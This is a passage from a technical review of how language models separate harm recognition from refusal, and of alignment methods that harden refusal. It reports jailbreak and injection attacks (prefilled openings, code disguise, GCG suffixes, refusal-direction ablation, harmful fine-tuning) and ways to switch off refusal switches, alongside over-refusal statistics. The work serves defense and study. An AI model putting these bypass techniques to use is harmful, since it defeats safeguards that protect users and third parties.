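Harm and refusal normally go together, so a probe that separates refused requests from answered ones could be detecting either. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, told them apart by examining harmful requests that a model mistakenly answered and harmless ones that it mistakenly refused. They compared the model's vectors at the last token of the request and the last token of the template.

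At the end of the request, the vectors grouped by whether the request was harmful. A harmful request lay closer to other harmful requests even if the model answered it. At the end of the template, the vectors grouped by whether the model refused, so a harmful request that it answered lay closer to the harmless ones.

Subtracting average vectors at the end of the request gives a "harmfulness direction", much as the same subtraction at the template gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2 the two are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. Adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which harm and refusal call for opposite words. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Their examples show the pattern:

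| Request in question | Normal answer | Harmfulness direction added (cake) or reversed (bomb) | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No | No |

In the bomb example, the answer should have stayed "Certainly" if the refusal direction made a request seem harmful. It changed to "No", which suggests that the direction mainly pushes the model toward words of refusal. The harmfulness direction can't be doing the same thing, because adding it to the cake question produced a word of agreement. This is causal evidence that the model has a usable representation of harm separate from its tendency to refuse.

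*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also found that removing every template token after the request greatly reduced refusal, which led the researchers to compare the two positions. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues had found that Llama 2 still withheld seriously harmful answers to most requests without its usual markers, but their prompts kept some closing text. With nothing after the request, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The loss of refusal would be better evidence that the model relies on the template to refuse if it still answered ordinary questions normally.

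### From attention to the MLPs

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, traced how recognizing harm leads to refusing in 18 pairs of base and chat models. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters. To measure recognition, the researchers fitted probes to what each attention module and MLP adds to the residual stream. To measure refusal, they converted the vector $h$ before and after each module into word probabilities, as if it were the model's final vector, and computed

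$$E(h) = \log\frac{P_h(\text{refusal words})}{P_h(\text{compliance words})}.$$

A module "writes" refusal to the extent that it raises this score more for harmful requests than for harmless ones. For example, an MLP that raises it by 2 for harmful requests and 0.5 for harmless ones writes 1.5.

In all 36 models, probes detected harm more easily in the attention outputs than in the MLP outputs, especially in early layers. Chat training did not systematically improve this detection, but it strengthened the MLPs' writing toward refusal words in all 18 pairs of base and chat models. Attention's writing toward those words strengthened in only 12 pairs. The last quarter of the network contributed a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive writing before chat training and 64% after it. The MLPs' writing also became more specific to refusal words. It was 1.1 times as strong toward them as toward matched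 control words in the base models, and 4.2 times as strong in the chat models.

Weng and colleagues tested whether the two stages are connected by pairing harmful and harmless prompts and copying attention outputs from one run into the other at selected layers. They then repeated the swap while resetting the MLP outputs in selected later layers to their original values. Each cell in the table gives the number of replies out of 100 for the unaltered model, then for the attention swap, then for the swap with the MLPs reset, all with reasoning turned off.

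| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 → 24 → 14 | 8 → 10 → 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 → 39 → 14 | 7 → 16 → 11 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 14 → 58 → 16 | 4 → 22 → 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 → 29 → 31 | 2 → 2 → 3 |

In three of the models, harm information in the attention outputs caused new refusals, and resetting the MLPs at later layers removed most of them. In a separate comparison on those models, resetting attention at the same layers undid much less of the shift in the refusal score. But the swap did nothing in Qwen3.5-9B and little in models that reasoned first. Even Gemma still refused most harmful requests after the swap, so the selected attention layers can't be the only route to refusal.

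Weng and colleagues made every swap at the last position, so their experiment, unlike Leong and colleagues' patching, can't show whether information about harm reaches that position directly from the request or through the other template tokens.

In a control run for another purpose, Weng and colleagues gave six pairs of models a plain-text prompt without a chat template, ending in "Assistant response:". Refusal writing was still stronger in the chat model of every pair, so the effect doesn't need the template's special tokens, but it may be weaker without them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the total was 6.2 with plain text, compared with 12.3 in a separate analysis that used the chat template.

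### Which weights store refusal

To locate refusal, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. Their largest test used 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered, along with 100 harmless requests chosen to reveal unnecessary refusals. The safety-trained model was RealSafe-R1-7B, a version of a DeepSeek reasoning model.

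| Weights copied | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLPs, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| MLPs, layers 8–11 only | 13 | 1 |
| Attention and MLPs, first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Attention and MLPs, second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |

The MLP weights clearly accounted for much more of the refusal than the attention weights did. But this model's MLPs contain about seven times as many weights as its attention modules, and Zong and colleagues did not compare equal numbers of weights. Copying the MLPs also transferred many mistaken refusals.

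When the researchers added MLP blocks one at a time, choosing the one that helped most at each step, they chose layers 8–11 first in all six combinations of model and test set. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the second pair of models, built on Llama-3.1-8B, that block alone produced only two, zero and one refusals out of 30 on the three test sets. The blocks also interact. In the larger test, six of the seven blocks produced 64 refusals, and adding the last one reduced this to 61.

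The middle layers matter most here, whereas chat models write refusals most strongly near the end of the network. These findings may describe different stages. A middle layer could mark a request as one to refuse without yet making any particular word more likely, and a measure based on word probabilities would then show the change only in later layers.

Neither study contradicts anchoring. An MLP applies the same weights at every token position, so refusal could be stored almost entirely in MLP weights and still depend on what those weights compute at the template tokens.

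An earlier result pointed to the MLPs too. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) ranked the MLP neurons in three models by how much safety training changed their activity. Copying the activity of the top 20,000 neurons, about 3% to 6% of the total, from the safety-trained version into the earlier one recovered more than 90% of the safety gain. Copying the activity of random neurons from the same layers had no such effect. But the safety training had adjusted only the MLP layers, so the experiment couldn't show whether training would otherwise store refusal in attention.

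### Harm pressure in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In an experiment by Anthropic's interpretability team, attention did more than pass along information about harm. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They describe the work as preliminary.

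The model still encoded the right answer. An internal feature that marks correct answers was more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases. Some attention heads normally attend to that option and carry its letter forward, but under harm pressure they often attended to the wrong one. The error therefore arose in attention rather than in a later layer that reversed the choice.

An attention head scores a token by comparing a query from the attending position with a key from that token. Goel and colleagues found a query-side feature they call "refuse and redirect", which is active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative. Combined with key-side features for harmful phrases, it lowered the attention score. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. Lowering some attention weights raises others, which could also contribute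 to shifts like the sink divergence that Liu and colleagues measured.

Suppressing the refuse-and-redirect feature restored accuracy to 93%, even when the researchers suppressed it only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads. Adding the harm feature to the incorrect option raised accuracy to 81%, but suppressing it on the correct option did not reliably help. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may assess harm over many layers before the result reaches a single refusal feature.

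This is strong evidence that the model used the harmful content of the prompt, because the interventions changed its answers in the predicted direction. It's less clear how much we can learn from it about ordinary refusal, since the model chose a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The attention patterns that Goel and colleagues display were at the line breaks after the answer options, which resembles what Leong and colleagues found at a closing quotation mark.

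### Refusal before safety training

The base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku got every question right with or without the harmful statement, so this kind of withholding appeared only after pretraining. Other parts of refusal seem to start in pretraining. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the base version of Qwen3-8B gave harmful replies to 33.3% of a set of harmful prompts, most of them disguised, compared with 65.5% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 72.1% for that of Gemma-2-9B. Not every harmless reply is a refusal, but Qwen's base model also used stock refusal phrases on 17.2% of harmless prompts with alarming wording. Base models could have learned to refuse from refusals in their pretraining text, some perhaps written by earlier chatbots.

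A base model's refusal direction can also cause refusals in its fine-tuned versions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took a refusal direction from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and added it to a version with supervised fine-tuning. That version then refused 85% of inputs, more than the base model did when the same direction was added to it. The direction worked less well in the Instruct version, which had also gone through preference training. In all three versions the best refusal direction came from layer 11, in the block that Zong and colleagues' searches selected first.

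Fine-tuning therefore seems to amplify and redirect something that pretraining produced. It may also reorganize how the model represents harm. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that fine-tuning appears to have combined Claude 3.5 Haiku's pretrained features for specific kinds of harm into a general feature for harmful requests. This is compatible with Weng and colleagues' finding that recognition did not improve, because a probe can combine the specific features without a general one.

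### Whether the training method matters

A model can respond to the content of a request without detecting whether the request is harmful. If it refuses "Where can I shoot a good photo?", the word "shoot" probably triggered the refusal. Nguyen and colleagues compared their three training methods on 250 of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts. The table shows the share each model refused.

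| Model | Base | Plain supervised training | Supervised training with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Plain supervised training produced the most mistaken refusals in every model. Adding written reasoning almost eliminated them in Gemma but left many in Llama. *Refuse without Refusal* reports that training on the reasons for refusing, without the stock refusal sentence, reduces false refusals while preserving safety. So at least some of the reliance on alarming words seems to come from the replies used in training.

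The internal differences support the same conclusion. In all three models, plain supervised training and ORPO produced refusal directions more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. In Gemma, the first two methods spread the effect on refusal fairly evenly over the components tested, while training with reasoning concentrated it in a few late MLPs. ORPO needs pairs of replies, so it used a different set of examples, and the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

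Reliance on the template may also depend on the training method, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test this. Running their nine fine-tuned models both with the usual closing template and with plain text in its place would show whether some methods lead to more reliance than others.

### Recognition at the request, decision at the template

The best evidence on how to reconcile the two views comes from models whose refusal had weakened. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 138 versions of eight chat models, all fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model answered had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

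The researchers fitted harm probes to each original chat model, at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template, and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. They measured how far apart the probe placed the two kinds of request:

$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score for harmful requests} - \text{mean score for harmless requests}}{\text{spread of the scores}}.$$

"Retention" is this distance in the fine-tuned model divided by the distance in the original. If $d'$ falls from 10 to 4, retention is 0.4.

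| Position | Median retention, refusal weakened | Median retention, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Last token of the template | 0.38 | 0.87 |

Even a model that answered 91.7% of harmful requests separated them from harmless ones at the end of the request. By the end of the template, the harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side, and those that a model answered had moved furthest. The more often fine-tuning led a model to answer harmful requests, the lower its retention at the template (rank correlation −0.87).

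Some of this drift is unrelated to harm. A probe for whether a request was long or short also lost accuracy at the template, with retention of 0.58 in models whose refusal had weakened and 0.72 in the others. On requests from sources not used to train the harm probes, retention in the models with weakened refusal fell to 0.84 at the request, while at the template it was 0.46. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position, but the results fit a process in which the model detects harm from the request, then produces a refusal at the end of the template, and in which the second step is much easier to damage.

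Most of the evidence for the two views is compatible with that process, and only their stronger versions conflict. Leong and colleagues' patching counts against the idea that the template is only a place to read the result. Two other findings count against the idea that refusal needs the special tokens. Chat models showed stronger refusal writing on Weng and colleagues' plain-text prompts, and Llama 2 did not answer many more harmful requests without its markers.

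Combining two of these methods would test whether information about harm reaches the last template token directly from the request or through the template tokens in between. A researcher could add the harmfulness direction at the request tokens of "How to make a cake" and confirm that the model refuses. A second run would add the same direction but hold every template token before the last one at its original, harmless state, while the last token could still attend directly to the altered request. If the model still refused, the information would not need to pass through the other template tokens, whereas if it gave the recipe, those tokens would be carrying the information.

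Repeating both runs with a plain-text ending would show whether the template itself matters or whether any tokens after the request could play the same role.

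## Ways to make alignment training take the architecture into account

Ordinary safety fine-tuning scores only a model's replies, so the model can learn refusal in whichever part of the network is easiest to train. In architecture-aware alignment, the developer chooses the loss, inputs or trainable parts of safety training to account for this. Some of the methods already described do so. Position-enhanced fine-tuning changes the position numbers, Surgery penalizes certain shifts in attention to the sink, and training on refusals that follow a harmful opening puts more of the training signal deeper in the reply. Any-Depth Alignment also exploits the architecture, by re-inserting the assistant header, but it needs no training.

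Other proposals change how the input marks each token's role, what constraints training places on the model's internal vectors, or which part of the network controls refusal. Any of these might remove the model's reliance on an incidental structure, spread it over several structures, or shift it to a structure the developer has chosen.

### Marking the role of every token

A chat template marks roles with a few special tokens. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, point out that this signal is likely to weaken over a long text, and that attackers who learn the special tokens can exploit them. Their method instead adds a learned role vector to every token:

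$$e_m = E^{\text{token}}[x_m] + E^{\text{role}}[h_m].$$

Here $x_m$ is the token at position $m$, and $h_m$ is its role (system, user, outside data or the model's own output). If the vector for "delete" is (3, 1) and the vector for outside data is (0.5, −0.2), a "delete" from a web page enters the network as their sum, (3.5, 0.8). With vectors of 4,096 entries, the four roles add only 16,384 numbers to the model. The application assigns the roles, so nobody can change them by typing.

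Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B and then gave it data to process that contained a hidden command to print "hacked". The table shows how often the model resisted, averaged over four versions of the attack.

| Fine-tuning data | Place of the hidden command | Special tokens only | With role vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | End of the data | 50.6% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary instructions | Beginning and end | 50.7% | 61.1% |
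| Instructions and attacks | End of the data | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Instructions and attacks | Beginning and end | 82.9% | 90.3% |

The last two rows test reliance on position. After training on attacks much like those at the end of the data, the model resisted less well when the command also appeared at the beginning. Repeating the command may have contributed, but it made no difference to the model with only special tokens and no attack training. Role vectors reduced the drop from about 16 points to 9.5, so they weakened the dependence on position but did not remove it.

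The vectors had little effect on the quality of ordinary replies. In a second set of experiments, with Llama-3-8B, they also made the model more resistant to jailbreak prompts, although the training data contained no harmful requests. On 691 harmless prompts, one of the three models in that set complied about 10 points more often with role vectors, and the other two slightly less often. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers limited protection against attacks adapted to the model.

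Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the vectors of data tokens instead of adding something to them. The rotation takes the entries in pairs:

$$(a, b) \;\mapsto\; (-b, a).$$

If a token's vector is (3, 1), it becomes (−1, 3) when the token appears in data. The new vector has the same length as the old one and is perpendicular to it. The method adds no trainable parameters.

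The researchers fine-tuned six pretrained models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions that included no attacks. They compared the rotation with role vectors and with a version that had only special tokens and a prompt identifying which part was data. Their separation score is high if a model follows an extra instruction when it appears among the instructions but ignores the same one when it appears in the data. The table gives results for four of the models. Its last column shows the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instruction following.

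| Model | Special tokens | Role vectors | Rotation | AlpacaEval, special tokens → rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 80.3% → 78.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 81.3% → 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 85.3% → 83.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 76.3% → 76.1% |

The separation score rose most in Mistral 7B, by 44 points. But with the rotation, Mistral carried out only 25.3% of the instructions it was supposed to follow in this test, compared with 45.0% without it. Zverev and colleagues attribute this drop to a brittle measure, because Mistral's AlpacaEval score rose slightly.

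The benefit of role vectors largely disappeared in this study. Wu and colleagues had found that role vectors reduced attack success on Llama-2-13B from 49% to 34% when the hidden command came at the end of the data. On nearly the same test, Zverev and colleagues found that role vectors reduced it only from 45.3% to 44.2%, while the rotation reduced it to 31.4%. Role vectors may have helped so little because their signal fades in later layers. With both methods, a probe could identify a token's role perfectly at the input, but in later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, role vectors lost this advantage over special tokens, while the rotation kept more of it.

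Zverev and colleagues also varied where the hidden command appeared. Averaged over the six models, the rotation reduced attack success from 45.6% to 28.1% when the command was at the end of the data, but only from 45% to 36% when it was at both the start and the end. Most of the smaller reduction came from Qwen3 and Mistral. In the other four models, attack success either rose or fell by at most 3.4 points.

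The researchers confirmed that the rotation itself affects behavior by giving the tokens of a hidden instruction unrotated vectors. With the text unchanged, Llama 3.1 8B carried out the instruction almost twice as often. The model had therefore learned to rely on a structure that its developers chose. That structure isn't incidental to deciding whose instructions to obey, because the software sets it according to the source of the text. But a rotation can't indicate whether a user's own request is harmful, so it doesn't address refusal's reliance on incidental features.

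### Suppressing the refusal direction during training

If a single direction carries most of a model's refusal, anything that disturbs that direction can switch refusal off. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, fine-tune a model to refuse while they randomly remove this direction from its activations. With $\hat r$ as the refusal direction scaled to length one, the removal changes a vector $v$ to

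$$v' = v - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} v).$$

DeepRefusal selects each layer with probability $p$, then each token position within a selected layer with the same probability, and removes the direction $\hat r$ there. For example, if $\hat r$ is (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). At the usual setting of $p = 0.5$, the method removes the direction at about a quarter of all layer-token pairs. The model can lower its loss only by producing a refusal despite these removals.

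The researchers combine this with refusals that follow a harmful opening. Writing $\tilde\pi_\theta$ for the model's predictions under random suppression, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \log \tilde\pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}) - (1-\alpha)\log \tilde\pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $h_{\le k}$ is the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, $r$ is a refusal and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The second term covers ordinary examples, in which $y$ is a refusal or a helpful answer depending on the request.

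The table shows attack success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last two columns use the same training data, so the comparison isolates the effect of suppression.

| Attack | Original model | Training without suppression | Training with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled harmful opening | 86.8% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Request disguised as code (CodeAttack) | 87.1% | 46.7% | 0.2% |
| Machine-generated suffix (GCG) | 24.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% |
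| Removing the original model's refusal direction | 92.5% | 76.6% | 0.4% |
| Removing a direction recomputed after training | 92.5% | 77.7% | 0.2% |

After training, removing the recomputed refusal direction didn't work in Llama 3, and removing directions found by three other methods also failed at least 98% of the time. If training had only moved refusal to a new direction, removing the recomputed one would have worked, so refusal in this model probably now depends on several directions. In Llama 2, removing the old direction never worked after training, but removing the recomputed one worked 36.9% of the time, so part of the refusal had probably just moved.

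When the training data left out the harmful openings, attacks that removed the direction still failed, but prefilling attacks succeeded 83.7% of the time. This suggests that a method has to address refusal's reliance on a direction and its reliance on the opening words separately. None of the tests changed the chat template, so refusal may still depend on the same few template tokens, even if it uses more directions at those tokens.

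The protection also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. On 200 harmless prompts chosen to provoke refusals, Llama 3 refused 20.0% when trained without suppression, 28.5% at $p=0.5$ and 49.5% when training always suppressed the direction. Weaker suppression doesn't solve this, because at $p=0.3$ removing the recomputed direction still worked 73.5% of the time. Llama's math accuracy fell from 75.4% in the original model to 72.4%, and its conversation score fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10, though most of the drop in conversation score also occurred without suppression. The method also left Mistral-7B vulnerable to requests disguised as code, which still succeeded 73.5% of the time.

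### Training harm recognition and refusal together

Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harm at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the template, largely in different directions. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how attacks use this separation in Llama-3.1-8B. Role-play prompts left the harm signal in place but suppressed refusal. Requests reworded by another model suppressed the harm signal, and requests disguised as code suppressed both. Once the model was writing a harmful reply, the harm signal returned strongly for the first two kinds of attack and more weakly for code.

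HARC trains the model to activate both directions whenever a request is harmful. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the model's vector at the last token of the request, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the refusal direction and the vector at the template token that follows. The losses for harmful and harmless requests are

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m-p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m-p_{\text{ref}}),$$

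$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}}),$$

with a margin $m$ of 0.5. A harmful request with cosines of 0.4 and 0.1 would have a loss of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The method applies the same formulas to the average vector over the first 32 tokens of the reply, using directions measured there. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prompt}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reply}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}},$$

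where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ keeps predictions on harmless conversations close to the original model's, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss for writing a refusal. The training acts on two to four layers and measures the directions again every 200 steps.

Each formula adds two separate terms, so a model can lower the refusal term without making refusal depend on the harm signal. Chua and colleagues describe their "coupling" as indirect, and they report that the two directions became much more similar in the layers they trained.

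The table shows results before and after training. Harm is an average rating of replies to four kinds of attack, scaled from 0 to 1. XSTest and CoCoNot measure mistaken refusals.

| Model | Harm, all attacks | Harm, CodeAttack | XSTest refused | CoCoNot refused | Grade-school math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.43 → 0.09 | 0.35 → 0.29 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% | 74.4% → 75.6% |
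| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.13 | 0.42 → 0.34 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% | 80.8% → 80.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.62 → 0.06 | 0.69 → 0.24 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% | 93.2% → 89.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.52 → 0.15 | 0.63 → 0.44 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% | 93.2% → 93.6% |

The smaller models became much safer with almost no side effects. The larger ones also became safer, but they refused harmless requests more often, and the increase on CoCoNot was large for Qwen-2.5-72B. CodeAttack remained the most harmful attack on every model. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC strengthens an existing harm signal, which is very weak in these models when a request is formatted as code.

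Chua and colleagues have good evidence that their internal losses help, but much less evidence that training refusal at both the prompt positions and the reply makes it harder to defeat. On the three attacks they used to compare versions of the method, Llama's average harm was 0.23 without either loss, 0.12 when they trained only the prompt positions, 0.11 when they trained only the reply, and 0.12 when they trained both. Qwen did slightly better with the prompt positions alone. Training both was meant to give the model a second chance to refuse, and it did produce the fewest mistaken refusals on XSTest.

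HARC's loss also depends on the template, because it requires the refusal direction to be active at a particular template token. Leong and colleagues described a similar arrangement as a weakness, though HARC adds the reply as a second place where the direction must be active. The HARC experiments varied the wording of requests but did not move or replace the template. Training HARC with several closing formats and testing it with an unseen one would show whether its refusal still depends on that token.

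### Giving refusal a place of its own

A developer can also let refusal concentrate in one place and choose that place. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, began every reply in the training data with one of two new tokens, one for refusals and one for answers. After fine-tuning, the probability of the refusal token measures how strongly the model leans toward refusing. The developer sets a threshold, and the software inserts the refusal token whenever its probability is above that threshold. A request with a probability of 0.3 would get a refusal at a threshold of 0.2 and usually an answer at 0.5.

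In tests with Llama-3-8B, moving the threshold changed the refusal rate without retraining. A lower threshold catches more requests that the model should refuse but also more that it should answer. Adding harmless examples that resemble the refused ones improved this trade-off. With five refusal tokens for different reasons, such as safety or a question too vague to answer, the researchers could also suppress one kind of refusal at a time. The method replaces a stock phrase such as "I cannot" with a token that software can read and control, but the decision still comes at the start of the reply, as in shallow alignment.

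A safety adapter puts the decision in a separate set of weights. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, leave the original model unchanged and attach a small network that reads its internal vectors. The adapter produces its own scores for the next token, and the system mixes the two sets:

$$\text{softmax}\big[\lambda\, z_{\text{base}} + (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{adapter}}\big].$$

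Suppose "Sure" and "I" are the only possible first tokens. If the original model scores them 2 and 0, it picks "Sure" 88% of the time. If the adapter scores them 0 and 3, averaging the two sets of scores gives 1 and 1.5, and "I" becomes more likely, at 62%.

A second adapter can classify the request and, if it seems safe, set $\lambda$ to 1 so that only the original model handles it. Krishna and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, a chat model with no explicit safety training, and compared it with ordinary safety fine-tuning using LoRA.

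| Version of Zephyr-7B | Conversation score | General knowledge | Harm score (StrongREJECT) | Safety on JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.07 | 51.2% | 0.58 | 15% |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 6.37 | 46.0% | 0.04 | 66% |
| Small adapter with classifier | 6.89 | 48.7% | 0.04 | 74% |
| Copy of the last two layers with classifier | 7.07 | 50.2% | 0.11 | 55% |

The small adapter was as safe as ordinary fine-tuning and lost less general ability, while adding under 2% to the computation. Most of this advantage came from the classifier. Without it, the best setting of the same adapter cut the harm score by only 45% and lost more conversation quality. The tests in the table don't directly measure refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, which the classifier is most likely to misjudge.

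The adapter makes the decision in a known place, but it still relies on the original model's internal vectors. If its classifier learned to detect harm from the template tokens, it would fail when those tokens changed, much like an ordinary model whose refusal relied on them. Krishna and colleagues did not report a test with a different template.

The most extreme version reduces the refusal decision to one bit. In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) insert a module halfway through Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that reads the whole prompt in both directions and sets the bit to 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe. To make the reply depend on the bit, they train the upper layers on pairs of examples with the same harmless prompt. One example has the bit at 1 and a helpful answer, and the other has the bit at 0 and a refusal, so the model can only use the bit to determine which reply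 to give.

| Setting | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit fixed at "safe" | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit fixed at "unsafe" | 0.0% | 100% |
| Bit set from the end-of-turn token | 32.8% | 99.5% |
| Bit set from the average over the prompt | 32.4% | 99.5% |

The bit controls refusal almost perfectly, but the module that sets it is poor at telling harmless prompts from harmful ones. It detected nearly every harmful prompt but also made the model refuse two thirds of the harmless ones. The method's attack success rate of between 0% and 0.7% is therefore less impressive, since a model that refuses most borderline requests will resist many attacks.

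The last two rows compare two places to read the decision. Both places gave nearly the same result, so the decision doesn't depend on reading one special token. This comparison is less informative than moving a token would be, because Feng and colleagues trained the module to give the same decision at every position.

### Easy to find and easy to remove

When refusal has a known location, a developer can see when the model is about to refuse, adjust how readily it does so, and repair mistakes without retraining everything. Anyone who has the weights gets the same control, and can hold the safety bit at 1, force the token for an answer, or set $\lambda$ to 1. Removing the adapter from Zephyr would return the original model, which was safe on only 15% of JailbreakBench.

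Ordinary refusal is also easy to remove, as Arditi and colleagues and Qi and colleagues found, which limits the loss of security. HARC has no obvious switch, but Chua and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid it, about as easily as it undoes plain supervised refusal training. They think this is because HARC changes only a small part of the network's activity, which they also think is why it does little harm to other abilities. Undoing circuit breakers, a method that changes the model's vectors more broadly, took about 400 examples.

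If the developer keeps the weights private, outsiders can't operate the switch directly, but they can try to fool whatever sets it. In the adapter system, a request wrongly judged "safe" goes to a model that rarely refuses on its own. The safety-bit model has a partial backup. With the bit fixed at "safe," it still refused 39.0% of harmful prompts, almost as many as the original model, so the old refusal mechanism was evidently still largely in place. Adding an adapter to a model that already refuses well could provide a stronger backup, but it would also keep whatever incidental structures that model's refusal relies on.

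## Whether architecture-aware alignment can succeed

Several of these methods reduced one kind of reliance but not another. For example, suppressing the refusal direction during training did little to stop prefilled replies unless the training data also contained harmful openings. There are three main arguments that such methods will keep falling short, and a fourth that developers should change what they teach instead.

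### Endless patching

*The Illusion of Role Separation* argues that finding and fixing shortcuts one at a time is "fundamentally limited". The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. In any training set, some features that have nothing to do with the intended rule still predict the right answer.
2. If the developer changes the data so that one of these features stops working, the model learns the next easiest one.
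3. Developers should therefore strengthen the "invariant signals", those that really do mark the difference between roles.

The evidence for the second premise is that, once the researchers had stopped Llama from using the type of task as a shortcut, it turned out to be using closeness to the start of the text. They expected further shortcuts but did not report finding a third.

Even if more shortcuts exist, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a developer can vary many features at once. Suppose ten features always match the role in training. They can be combined in 1,023 ways, but the developer only has to vary the ten features. Once each feature changes at random, any rule that depends on one of them produces errors. The argument holds only for features that nobody has thought to vary.

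A stronger signal could help with those, since a model that can easily detect the role should rely less on other cues. There is some evidence for this, because the gap in position numbers made Llama less dependent on task types even though it has nothing to do with them. But adding swapped examples to the training data helped much more, so this kind of patching was clearly better for a shortcut the researchers already knew about.

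It is also hard to say which signals are invariant. *The Illusion of Role Separation* includes both the delimiters and the order of the system and user text. But order shows which text is the developer's only if the developer always speaks first, so "obey the earlier text" is another shortcut in conversations where the developer adds a message later.

The proposed remedy is hardest to apply to refusal, because software can mark who wrote a text but not whether a request is harmful. The remaining options are to vary the training data or to train the model to strengthen its own signal for harm. HARC takes the second approach, and it worked poorly on requests disguised as code, where that signal was already weak.

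### Sensitivity that training can't remove directly

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (May 2026) presents a theory that gives a mathematical reason to doubt that architecture-aware alignment can succeed. The theory concerns how refusal responds to small changes in a prompt that leave its harmful meaning intact.

The theory treats the prompt's token vectors, $X$, as numbers that can change smoothly. Some small changes affect the harmful meaning, as the model interprets it, and others don't. Let $Y$ be the direction in the model's final vectors that separates answering from refusing. The gradient $J(X)^{*}Y$ gives the effect of each small change in the prompt on the model's position along $Y$. Removing the part of the gradient that involves harmful meaning leaves the refusal-escape direction:

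$$R_Y(X) = P_{\mathcal{U}(X)^{\perp}}\big(J(X)^{*}Y\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{U}(X)$ is the set of directions that change the harmful meaning, and $P_{\mathcal{U}(X)^{\perp}}$ removes them. For example, if a prompt had only two numbers, one for harm and one for tone, and the gradient were (3, 1), the refusal-escape direction would be (0, 1). If the model refused only because of harm, this direction would be zero. A nonzero value means that refusal also relies on other features, because a very small change in them shifts refusal while the harmful meaning stays the same.

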